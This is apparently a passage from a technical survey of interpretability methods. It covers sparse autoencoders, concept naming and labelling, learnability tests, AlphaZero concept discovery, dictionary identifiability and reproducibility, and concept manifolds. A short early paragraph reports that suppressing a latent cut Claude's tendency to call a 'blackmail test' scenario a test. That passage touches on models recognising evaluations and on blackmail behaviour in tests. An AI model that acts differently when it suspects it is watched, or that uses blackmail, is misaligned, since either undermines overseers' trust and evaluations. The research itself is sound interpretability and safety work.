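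| How it gets from activation to result | One matrix and a simple non-linearity | One matrix per layer and the model's own output step | A whole language model, whose steps are hard to trace |
| Cost | Training a large dictionary | Computing slopes for about 1,000 short passages | Training two language models, then writing hundreds of tokens per activation |

Of the three methods, only SAEs can find concepts without starting from words, so they can represent a detail of syntax that nobody has named. But researchers interpret a latent by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly, and these can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues describe a latent whose top examples were passages of scientific prose, which suggests a label such as "technical writing". The J-lens tokens for its dictionary vector included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages turned out to include hoaxes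 and April Fools' papers. When the team suppressed the latent in the blackmail test, responses describing the situation as a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50.

The same team also compared the three methods by having an AI agent use one at a time to assess 18 statements about what Claude Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. The J-lens did slightly better than the SAE overall and about as well as the NLA on four of the transcripts. It did much worse than the NLA on the other two, including the one with the Russian reply, where it scored 6.0 out of 10 while the NLA scored 9.9. The researchers took the correct answers from the earlier NLA study, which gave the NLA an advantage.

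In the Russian case, the NLA explanations mention Russian before the word "vodka" appears, but the J-lens readouts at those positions contain no Russian-related tokens. The J-lens may have missed a concept that was present but not ready to be put into words, or the verbalizer may have inferred it from weaker cues. The champagne test shows that the model could answer in Russian without "vodka", but it doesn't show when the idea of a Russian speaker first appeared. A probe trained on other texts to recognise Russian speakers could help settle this, but training it would first require collecting labels.

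## How can a concept be named and tested when no label exists for it?

A discovered concept vector comes without a name. A researcher has to work out what the inputs that activate it have in common, check that the proposed name fits, and find out whether the network uses the concept. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose a vector in an animal classifier activates on photographs with snow. A researcher who looks at a few examples and sees only wolves may wrongly name it "wolf", even though the vector has a clear meaning. Correctly naming it "snow" still wouldn't show whether later layers rely on snow to recognise wolves.

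### Automated labelling

Researchers usually use language models to name latents. When OpenAI did this for GPT-2's neurons, one model was given the passages in which a neuron was most active, with the neuron's value at each token, and wrote a short description. A second model used this description to predict the neuron's value at each token in other passages. The description's score depended on how well these predictions correlated with the real values.

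Suppose a latent has the values 0, 8, 0 and 4 on the words "the ferry left harbour", and its description is "boats". The second model might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual values is 0.87, even though the description misses "harbour", one of the two words that activate the latent, because the strongest activation dominates the score.

Descriptions based only on top activations have a similar weakness. Suppose a latent for V shapes is active on 1,000 photographs, and the 50 strongest activations all come from cat faces, which have the sharpest V in the dataset. A model given only those 50 will produce the description "cat faces". If the test then mixes similar photographs with random ones, this description will score nearly perfectly. But if only 200 of the 1,000 photographs show cats, the description is wrong for the other 800. A better test draws examples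 from the whole range of activation strengths.

### Naming a vector from a word list

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, propose a method that needs no examples for the naming step. It relies on CLIP's training, which gives a photograph and its caption similar vectors. A dictionary vector learned from CLIP's image activations can therefore be compared directly with the vector for a word. Rao and colleagues trained an SAE on photographs from CC3M, a large collection of web images, and took the 20,000 most frequent English words as their list $\mathcal{V}$. If $p_c$ is the dictionary vector of latent $c$ and $T(v)$ is CLIP's vector for the word $v$, the latent's name is

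$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \cos\left(p_c, T(v)\right)$$

Some of the resulting names describe properties that belong to no particular class, including "striped", "smiling" and "asleep". The top photographs for "asleep" show different species, and the name also fitted photographs from datasets outside the SAE's training data. However, the team chose them from the latents whose vectors were closest to their names, so these examples are better than average.

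In a user study, people judged whether a latent's top photographs shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it. They rated the latents well above CLIP's own neurons, which the team had named with an earlier method. Latents far from any word in CLIP's space tended to look less consistent, so a low cosine similarity can help flag a bad name. Some latents had a consistent meaning but an inaccurate name.

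Latents can get misleading names partly because of the word list. Two latents, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, both got the name "bridges". When the team added a longer phrase for each type to the list, each latent got the right one. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", each a city with a well-known bridge of that type. Someone who saw only the name "lisbon" might conclude that CLIP had a latent for the city. Natural language autoencoders don't use a fixed list, but their descriptions can contain false statements.

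### Can people learn the concept from examples?

A concept can be clear to people even if nobody has a word for it. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, therefore measure a cluster's learnability and describability separately. A participant sees ten photographs from a cluster and chooses which of two new photographs belongs with them. Learnability is the share of correct choices. To measure describability, the researchers replace the ten photographs with a short description and ask participants to make the same choice.

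They tested clusters from two networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. One, SeLa, sorts images into 3,000 clusters as it learns. For the other, MoCo, they used k-means to divide the activations into 3,000 clusters. They also measured how closely each cluster follows ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

$$\text{purity} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 1000}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the class labels in the cluster. Purity is 1 if all the photographs have the same label. It falls slowly as more classes are mixed in. An even mixture of two classes has a purity of 0.90, and an even mixture of about 32 has a purity of 0.5.

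The table gives the percentage of correct choices for ten clusters in each purity range. Guessing would give 50%. The wrong photograph came either from anywhere outside the cluster or from the cluster most similar to it.

| Purity | SeLa, random alternative | SeLa, similar alternative | MoCo, random alternative | MoCo, similar alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
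| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

When the alternatives were random, people learned clusters of intermediate purity almost as well as they learned ImageNet's own classes (99.0%). Laina and colleagues conclude that some clusters make sense to people without matching any label. This is right for individual labels, but a cluster that mixes 32 classes might still match the broader label "dog", since ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds.

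Scores were much lower when the alternatives were similar, which shows how easily a test can make a concept look better than it is. Laina and colleagues suspect that 3,000 clusters split the data too finely. The networks might also draw real distinctions that people can't see, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Descriptions worked about as well as examples. Except in the lowest purity range, people chose correctly 94–99% of the time with hand-written descriptions and 91–99% with automatic ones. For the automatic descriptions, the team captioned every photograph and picked the caption closest to the others in its cluster and furthest from those in other clusters. In SeLa's lowest range, people did better with hand-written descriptions than with examples (84.2% against 71.8%), because they can learn what to look for from a phrase such as "low quality photo" when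 the photographs have little else in common.

### Checking latents against annotations

User studies are slow, so other researchers compare latents with properties that people have already annotated. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets for this. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 312 attributes such as breast colour and pattern. COCO contains everyday scenes with labelled objects. The team trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on activations from CLIP and DINOv2.

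They counted a latent as present in a photograph if its value was above zero, and compared the result with the annotation. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Since splitting can spread an attribute over several latents, the method may combine up to three. It picks the latent that best matches the attribute, removes the photographs which that latent accounts for, looks for the latent that best matches the rest, and stops if the score no longer improves. Suppose the first four of six birds have striped bellies. Latent A is active on birds 1 and 2, and latent B on birds 3, 4 and 5. Alone, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.57. If activity in either latent counts as a sign of stripes, the pair correctly flags all four striped birds, with one false alarm on bird 5, and scores 0.89.

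Combining latents improved the match for every type of SAE, but every type still scored well below ordinary probes trained on the same attributes. Sets of one to three latents therefore missed much of the attribute information in the activations.

A good match can still be a coincidence, because a spotted breast usually comes with everything else that is typical of a species. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose breast changes from plain to spotted, and pairs of scenes with and without one object. They checked the results with a classifier and by hand. Their score is

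$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the latents matched to the new attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change in those matched to the old one. If the "spotted" latents switch on in six out of ten pairs and off in one, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. If the "plain" latents switch off in four and on in one, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.3, and the score is 0.8.

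On the birds, TopK SAEs matched the annotations better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but their score on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. A likely reason is that large dictionaries have latents for single species. Three of these could match "spotted breast" quite well without responding when someone repaints the breast. On COCO, most types of SAE also did worse on the edited pairs once their dictionaries grew very large, even though they matched the labels better. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

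### Concept cones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares an SAE's whole dictionary with that of a concept bottleneck model, which is trained on human concept labels and has one vector for each concept. A dictionary's concept cone is the set of all weighted sums of its vectors with nonnegative weights. If the SAE has found the human concepts, the bottleneck model's vectors should lie in or near the SAE's cone, and a few SAE latents should be enough to reconstruct each vector.

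Coverage measures how much of the human concept vectors the SAE's dictionary can rebuild in this way, as a share of their squared length. If the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can rebuild (0.6, 0.8) exactly. For (−0.6, 0.8), the best it can do is (0, 0.8), which gives a coverage of 0.64. (This ignores the penalty that Rocchi and colleagues add to keep the number of latents small.)

In tests of SAEs on three image networks, using CUB and ImageNet, coverage was misleading by itself. It was between 0.01 and 0.25 for trained TopK SAEs, but between 0.65 and 0.91 for SAEs with random weights, whose vectors point in all directions and so can rebuild almost anything. Predicting the human concept scores from the latents' values gave a more sensible measure, with an $R^2$ of 0.71–0.96 for trained SAEs and 0.20–0.85 for random ones.

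The prediction can combine all the latents, so a high $R^2$ doesn't mean that single latents correspond to human concepts. To check whether they do, Rocchi and colleagues assigned each latent to the human concept it correlated with most. They then compared the 20 most active latents for each photograph with the 20 most active human concepts. The F1 score for trained TopK SAEs was only 0.09–0.17. So the latents carry most of the information about the human concepts but divide it up differently.

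Such comparisons can't confirm a new concept, because annotations cover only concepts that someone had already thought of. CUB has an attribute for breast pattern, so a latent for breast pattern can score well, but a latent for a bird about to take off can score well only if an annotator thought of that concept. Klotz and colleagues average over attributes, so their score ignores any latent without a matching attribute. One of Rocchi and colleagues' measures of alignment averages over latents, so each latent that resembles no human concept lowers it. They call the human concepts a "partial reference" for this reason. Failing to find well-known concepts counts against an SAE, but a latent that matches none of them may be noise or a new concept.

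### Does the network use the concept?

Even a perfect name describes only when a latent is active. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activation and see what happens to the output. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, and steering adds more of its vector:

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - f_j d_j, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha d_j$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $f_j$ is the latent's value, $d_j$ is its dictionary vector, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Subtracting only one latent's contribution leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction would also remove that error, so the effect might come from removing the error rather than from editing the latent.

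If ablation changes the output, the network's answer on those inputs depended on what was removed. But the name could still be wrong because, as with TCAV, the vector may partly represent something else. A lack of effect is even harder to interpret. For example, if a later neuron takes the larger of two latents' values and both are 3, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both does.

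Rao and colleagues tested their naming method on a practical task by training a classifier on the named latents to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training photographs, landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds always on water. The classifier used only five latents per class. On test photographs without this pattern, it recognised 57.5% of the waterbirds on land. When the team kept only the latents whose names had to do with birds, this rose to 71.3%, and overall accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%. When they removed the bird latents instead, overall accuracy fell to 60.8%. The names were therefore accurate enough to separate birds from backgrounds. But the team had built the classifier to use only these latents, so the test doesn't show that CLIP itself uses them.

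Steering instead tests whether strengthening a concept is enough to produce a certain behaviour. It is most convincing when the concept's name predicts an effect that would otherwise be surprising, as with the code-error latent in Claude. But a strong push along a direction may change a network's behaviour even if the network rarely uses that direction.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used a gentler form of steering on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They computed a vector for each theme in a set of chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, then moved AlphaZero's activations slightly towards it. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme, and vectors that had detected their theme more accurately helped more. The steering formula also shrinks the original activation, which might change some moves by itself but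 wouldn't explain why the more accurate vectors worked better.

### Chess concepts without a name

These themes came from people. AlphaZero is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because it plays chess better than any human and was trained without human games. Still, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes and NMF to find many familiar chess concepts in its activations. A later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), searched for unfamiliar ones.

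AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues started from positions in AlphaZero's own games where two late versions of it preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something it had learned only recently. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector $v$ that scores the preferred line higher at every step:

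$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the rejected line. In practice the inequality has to be strict, because $v = 0$ would otherwise satisfy it. The L1 norm favours vectors that use few neurons. Reversing the inequality gives a concept that the preferred line avoids, such as the loss of a piece. The procedure uses no human labels, but it relies on AlphaZero's preferences between lines.

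Schut and colleagues then tested whether each vector was useful for teaching, and this removed 97.6% of them. For each vector, they collected positions in which it satisfied the same condition, and used them to train a student. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions. After training on some of the positions, it had to find AlphaZero's moves in others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

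A second filter tested for novelty. The team measured how well each vector could be rebuilt from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, first for positions from AlphaZero's own games and then for positions from grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it better, however many directions were used. This removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. This definition of novelty depends on which games people have played, so an idea could count as novel even if grandmasters understand it but seldom get the chance to use it.

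Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took a test much like Laina and colleagues' learnability test. Each first solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

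| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if the 13 concepts are treated as independent, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement but much weaker than it would be with the reported standard error.

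The cause of the improvement is less clear. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance, since each concept had only four. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves. The student networks had a comparison group trained on unrelated positions, but the human test, as they describe it, did not. They call the result a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed.

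The concepts are hard to put into words. In one puzzle, the natural move brings a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero instead attacks with the bishop first, which provokes a pawn move, and then retreats to the same square. The pawn move weakens the black king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn advance that exposes White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that the connection between the two puzzles isn't obvious. They found that the concept's vector was related to known concepts such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but neither describes it fully. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

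Another concept involved giving up material for space. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but missed a later queen move that was part of the plan. In a new puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues think this concept may need more examples.

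## Do the discovered concepts belong to the model or to the method?

Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts with one procedure, and another might have returned different vectors. The same doubt applies to every method of unsupervised concept discovery, because many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well. Researchers test for this by changing something that shouldn't affect the concepts, such as an SAE's random initialization, or something that should affect them greatly, such as whether the network has been trained.

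### Many dictionaries fit the same activations

The factorisation $A \approx UV$ rebuilds the activations from a dictionary $V$ and codes $U$. If $R$ is any invertible square matrix with one row per concept, then

$$UV = (UR)(R^{-1}V)$$

so the dictionary $R^{-1}V$, with the codes $UR$, gives exactly the same reconstruction. Some choices of $R$ only reorder or rescale the concept vectors, which does no harm, but most blend them into new ones. This is the identifiability problem. Reconstruction error can't distinguish between these dictionaries, so the choice depends entirely on the constraints a researcher adds.

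In the earlier factorisation example, NMF recovered the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The vectors (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0) also rebuild all four inputs exactly, but with the codes (2, −2), (0, 3), (2, 1) and (4, −4). NMF doesn't allow these codes because some of their entries are negative. A penalty on the number of non-zero entries would also favour the original codes, which have five non-zero entries instead of seven.

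Both constraints work here only because three of the four inputs contain a single concept. Suppose the inputs were (2, 3, 2) and (1, 3, 1), which each contain both concepts. The original dictionary gives the codes (2, 3) and (1, 3), and the blended one gives (2, 1) and (1, 2). Every code has two positive entries, so neither constraint favours either dictionary. An L1 penalty would even favour the blended one.

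### When sparsity gives a unique answer

Suppose a researcher already knows the dictionary and wants only the code. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use a classical condition for this case. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine similarity between any two dictionary vectors, ignoring its sign. If an activation is a sum of at most $k$ of the vectors, and

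$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

then no other code with $k$ or fewer entries produces the same activation.

Large dictionaries can't meet this condition at the sparsity people often use. In any set of 131,072 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, some pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.015, so the guarantee covers at most about 33 active latents. SAEs of that size often have 64 or 128. The condition is for the worst case, though, and randomly drawn dictionaries are very likely to satisfy a weaker condition that still makes the code unique.

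An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ vectors from a dictionary of $M$ "atoms", and that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together in some inputs, at sufficiently varied strengths. Earlier theorems showed that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity can fit the activations. The paper also proves that no dictionary of any size can fit them exactly with fewer than $K$ active vectors per input, and that any dictionary with fewer than $M$ vectors must use at least $2K$ of them for some inputs.

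The earlier dictionary could represent "cat facing left" with one active latent, instead of three for "animal", "cat" and "facing left", because the strengths of these three concepts never varied. If the strengths vary independently, each ratio between them gives a different direction, and no finite list of combined vectors can match every direction exactly.

Real activations probably don't meet these assumptions. Even with 1,000 atoms and three active at a time, 166 million combinations would have to occur. Some never do, such as those that include "giraffe" but not "animal". SAEs also only approximate activations, and a long enough list of combined vectors can come close to all of them. The theorems' conditions guarantee a unique answer, but the answer may be unique even when they aren't met. A unique best dictionary is still useful only if training finds it.

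### Training the same autoencoder twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the dictionary vectors. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents passed. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

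Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the dictionary size or the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more of their latents with one another than TopK SAEs did. This may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

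A latent that appears in only one run could be an artefact or could represent something real that the other runs missed. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of whether a model could use it to pick out the right passages. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents found in more runs had better descriptions.

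Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses. Their result also affects comparisons between published SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in its first Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so latents in neighbouring layers may be similar partly because of the shared seed.

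### Autoencoders trained on random networks

SAEs can produce easily described latents from a network that has learned nothing, so a good description isn't enough to show that a latent belongs to the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights, most of them drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix.

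For each SAE, a larger language model described 100 latents, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked words in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the trained and random networks scored nearly the same at every layer tested, but in the smallest, the trained network scored higher. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector each time a word occurred, and judgments based on the descriptions were then little better than guessing.

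The control suggests what the SAEs found in the random networks. A random network still receives the same input vector for "ferry" whenever the word occurs, and a different one for "harbour". An SAE can give each word a latent, and a latent for a single word is easy to describe. Some linear algebra shows how the pattern can survive random weights. If the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse code, a linear layer with random weights $W$ gives

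$$Wx = (WD)z$$

A linear map $W$ changes the dictionary from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the sparse code the same. Real networks aren't linear, but in small experiments a random non-linear layer seemed to preserve sparse structure and sometimes strengthen it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. The spread increased with depth in the trained networks, as expected if deeper latents respond to more general properties, but stayed low in the random ones. This is only a rough measure of abstractness, because the latents in the control also had a wide spread despite having no consistent meaning.

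A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, summarises replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers. They accepted the results but thought the automatic method of describing and scoring latents partly explained them. That seems right, since the scoring gives an abstract latent no more credit than a latent for one word. Heap and colleagues also say that SAEs may well capture more from a trained network than from a random one, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks.

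The study therefore undermines high average description scores as evidence about the model, because latents that reflect only the text can also produce them. The code-error latent in Claude is much harder to explain as a reflection of the text alone, because changing it altered the model's prediction about a program's output, and a random network has no such behaviour to alter.

### Making dictionaries more repeatable

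Artificial activations allow a stricter test, because the researcher knows which concepts went into them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true concepts while explaining about 71% of the variance. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that such results depend heavily on how the data is generated. Existing SAEs did well when there were relatively few concepts, all about equally common, but badly when there were many and some were much rarer than others, which is probably closer to real text and images.

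One remedy restricts where dictionary vectors can go. An ordinary SAE can place them anywhere in activation space, including far from any activation the network produces. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each dictionary vector $d_i$ to be a weighted average of real activations $z_j$:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij} z_j, \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

In tests on four vision models, slight changes to the training data could considerably change the dictionary learned by an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE). Older factorisation methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The archetypal constraint reduced the SAEs' instability. It requires each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of data points, and so to lie within the data's convex hull. Because it restricts only the dictionary, it works with TopK, JumpReLU and other encoders.

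The constraint can also exclude a correct vector. In the earlier giraffe example, other animals have the activation $a$ and giraffes have $a+g$. Every weighted average of these contains the full amount of $a$, so the dictionary can contain $a+g$, the absorbed solution, but not $g$ alone. Staying close to the data makes a dictionary more repeatable, but it favours combinations of concepts that occur together over the separate concepts.

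Choi and colleagues instead replace the encoder, because they suspected that training on the wrong codes from its single pass pushes different runs towards different dictionaries. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), searches for the best code for each activation separately, by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - W_{\text{dec}}f - b_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1, \qquad f \geq 0$$

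It then refits the values of the active entries without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage, and uses the result to update the dictionary. In the earlier example with three vectors in two dimensions, the encoder turned $d_1+d_2$ into the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the search gives (0.8, 0.8, 0), and refitting gives the correct code, (1, 1, 0). Another penalty discourages vectors that are active together from becoming too similar.

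ConSDL recovered the concepts almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On activations from two vision models and two small language models, its dictionary vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with their partners in another run. That is 17.6% above the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% above the best of them. The values in the codes had a correlation of 0.78 between runs, 13.3% above the best SAE design. Choi and colleagues tested only fairly small models, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The separate search also means that training requires more computation.

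Consistency between runs can be a misleading target. Without the penalty on similar vectors, ConSDL's dictionaries for CLIP agreed even more (0.85 instead of 0.78), but about 5,600 of their 12,288 vectors were near-duplicates. PCA is also highly repeatable on the same data, yet it blended the two concepts in the factorisation example. In the artificial tests, however, dictionaries that agreed more between runs tended to be closer to the truth (correlation 0.90). Low consistency is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that high consistency doesn't prove that a method has recovered the true concepts.

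The concepts that became repeatable were often narrow. A ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five related latents for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A larger ConSDL dictionary replaced a "golden retriever" latent with six latents for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. More careful coding can therefore make fine distinctions more reliable without making the concepts more abstract.

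### Which concepts should every dictionary find?

Peng and colleagues offer an explanation for why dictionaries disagree even if there is a single correct set of concepts. They prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atom will still recover the most common ones, if its sparsity is right and the data are varied enough. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, with the atoms in order from most to least common. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

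$$p_i \geq C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. Common atoms should therefore appear in every sufficiently good dictionary, while the choice of rare ones can vary.

The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, where $\sqrt{m}$ is about 360 for a dictionary of 131,072 atoms. The theory is more useful for its predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

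The first prediction was that many concepts in a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones. About 70% of the vectors in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share common concepts, and 26–59% of their vectors matched. With PCA, the median match rate was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

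The theory also predicts that a general concept lost in a medium-sized dictionary will return in a larger one. An SAE with room for only one latent can use it to cover a whole family of concepts. With a little more room, that latent splits into specific ones, and with enough room, the SAE can represent the general and specific concepts separately. The table shows an example for texts that start with the letter A. For each two-letter beginning, it gives the share of inputs that activate the SAE's "starts with A" latent.

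| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The earlier studies found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew, so this recovery is surprising. But Peng and colleagues also allowed the larger SAEs more active latents. When they gave the small SAEs as many as the largest, the dip in the middle disappeared. Overly strict sparsity may therefore matter more than size, which would fit the earlier finding that absorption rises when fewer latents can be active.

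These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also found more agreement between smaller SAEs. A large dictionary can contain a stable core of common concepts even if most of its latents are unstable. But the results don't establish that the stable concepts come from the model, because an SAE trained on a random network could also find the same common words every time. Peng and colleagues matched about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents across their two embedding models, including ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. These latents are therefore unlikely to be quirks of one SAE, but both models may share them because bearings and tariffs are distinctive topics in the texts.

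### Each design assumes a shape

All these remedies still treat a concept as a direction. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Sumedh Hindupur and others argued that an SAE's design makes a more specific assumption about how concepts are arranged, and that the SAE will miss concepts that violate it.

The non-linearity is one source of such assumptions. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it works well for a concept that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. A TopK latent is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest. If we ignore the offsets, doubling an activation doubles every pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged, so the same latents stay active. TopK therefore divides activation space by angle. If two concepts lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin, they activate the same latents and differ only in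 those latents' values.

Bhalla and colleagues saw these patterns when they mapped which latent was most active at each point in the part of Llama 3.1 8B's activation space that represents days of the week. The TopK SAE divided this region into wedges, while the SAE with an L1 penalty divided it with flat boundaries. Both SAEs used the same activations, so the difference in shape came from the SAEs.

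### Days of the week on a circle

Days of the week also show why a single direction may not be enough. Joshua Engels and others reported in 2024 that language models arrange them in a circle. An idealised version puts day $t$, counted from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{7}\right)$$

A direction that points towards Monday gives Monday a value of 1 and gives both Tuesday and Sunday a value of 0.62, so it doesn't distinguish the day after Monday from the day before. Two directions together identify every day, and moving forward one day is a rotation by about 51 degrees.

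An SAE's codes can't be negative, so it needs at least three dictionary vectors to reach every point in the plane. With only three, most days would activate two latents, whereas with seven, one for each day, each day needs to activate only one. Sparsity therefore favours seven separate latents, and someone who examined them one at a time would find seven clear concepts and no sign of the circle.

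Bhalla and colleagues found similar curves in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, years and colours. They call such a curve or surface a manifold. To test whether the model uses these shapes, they gradually moved activations from the average for one value, such as Wednesday, to the average for the next, such as Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This is good evidence that positions between the named values affect the output, though it doesn't show that the model computes by moving along the curve.

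An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways:

- In "capture", a small, fixed group of latents is active for every point, and their values give the position.
- In "shattering", each latent covers one stretch of the manifold, as with a separate latent for each day.
- In "dilution", many latents with partly overlapping ranges are active, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

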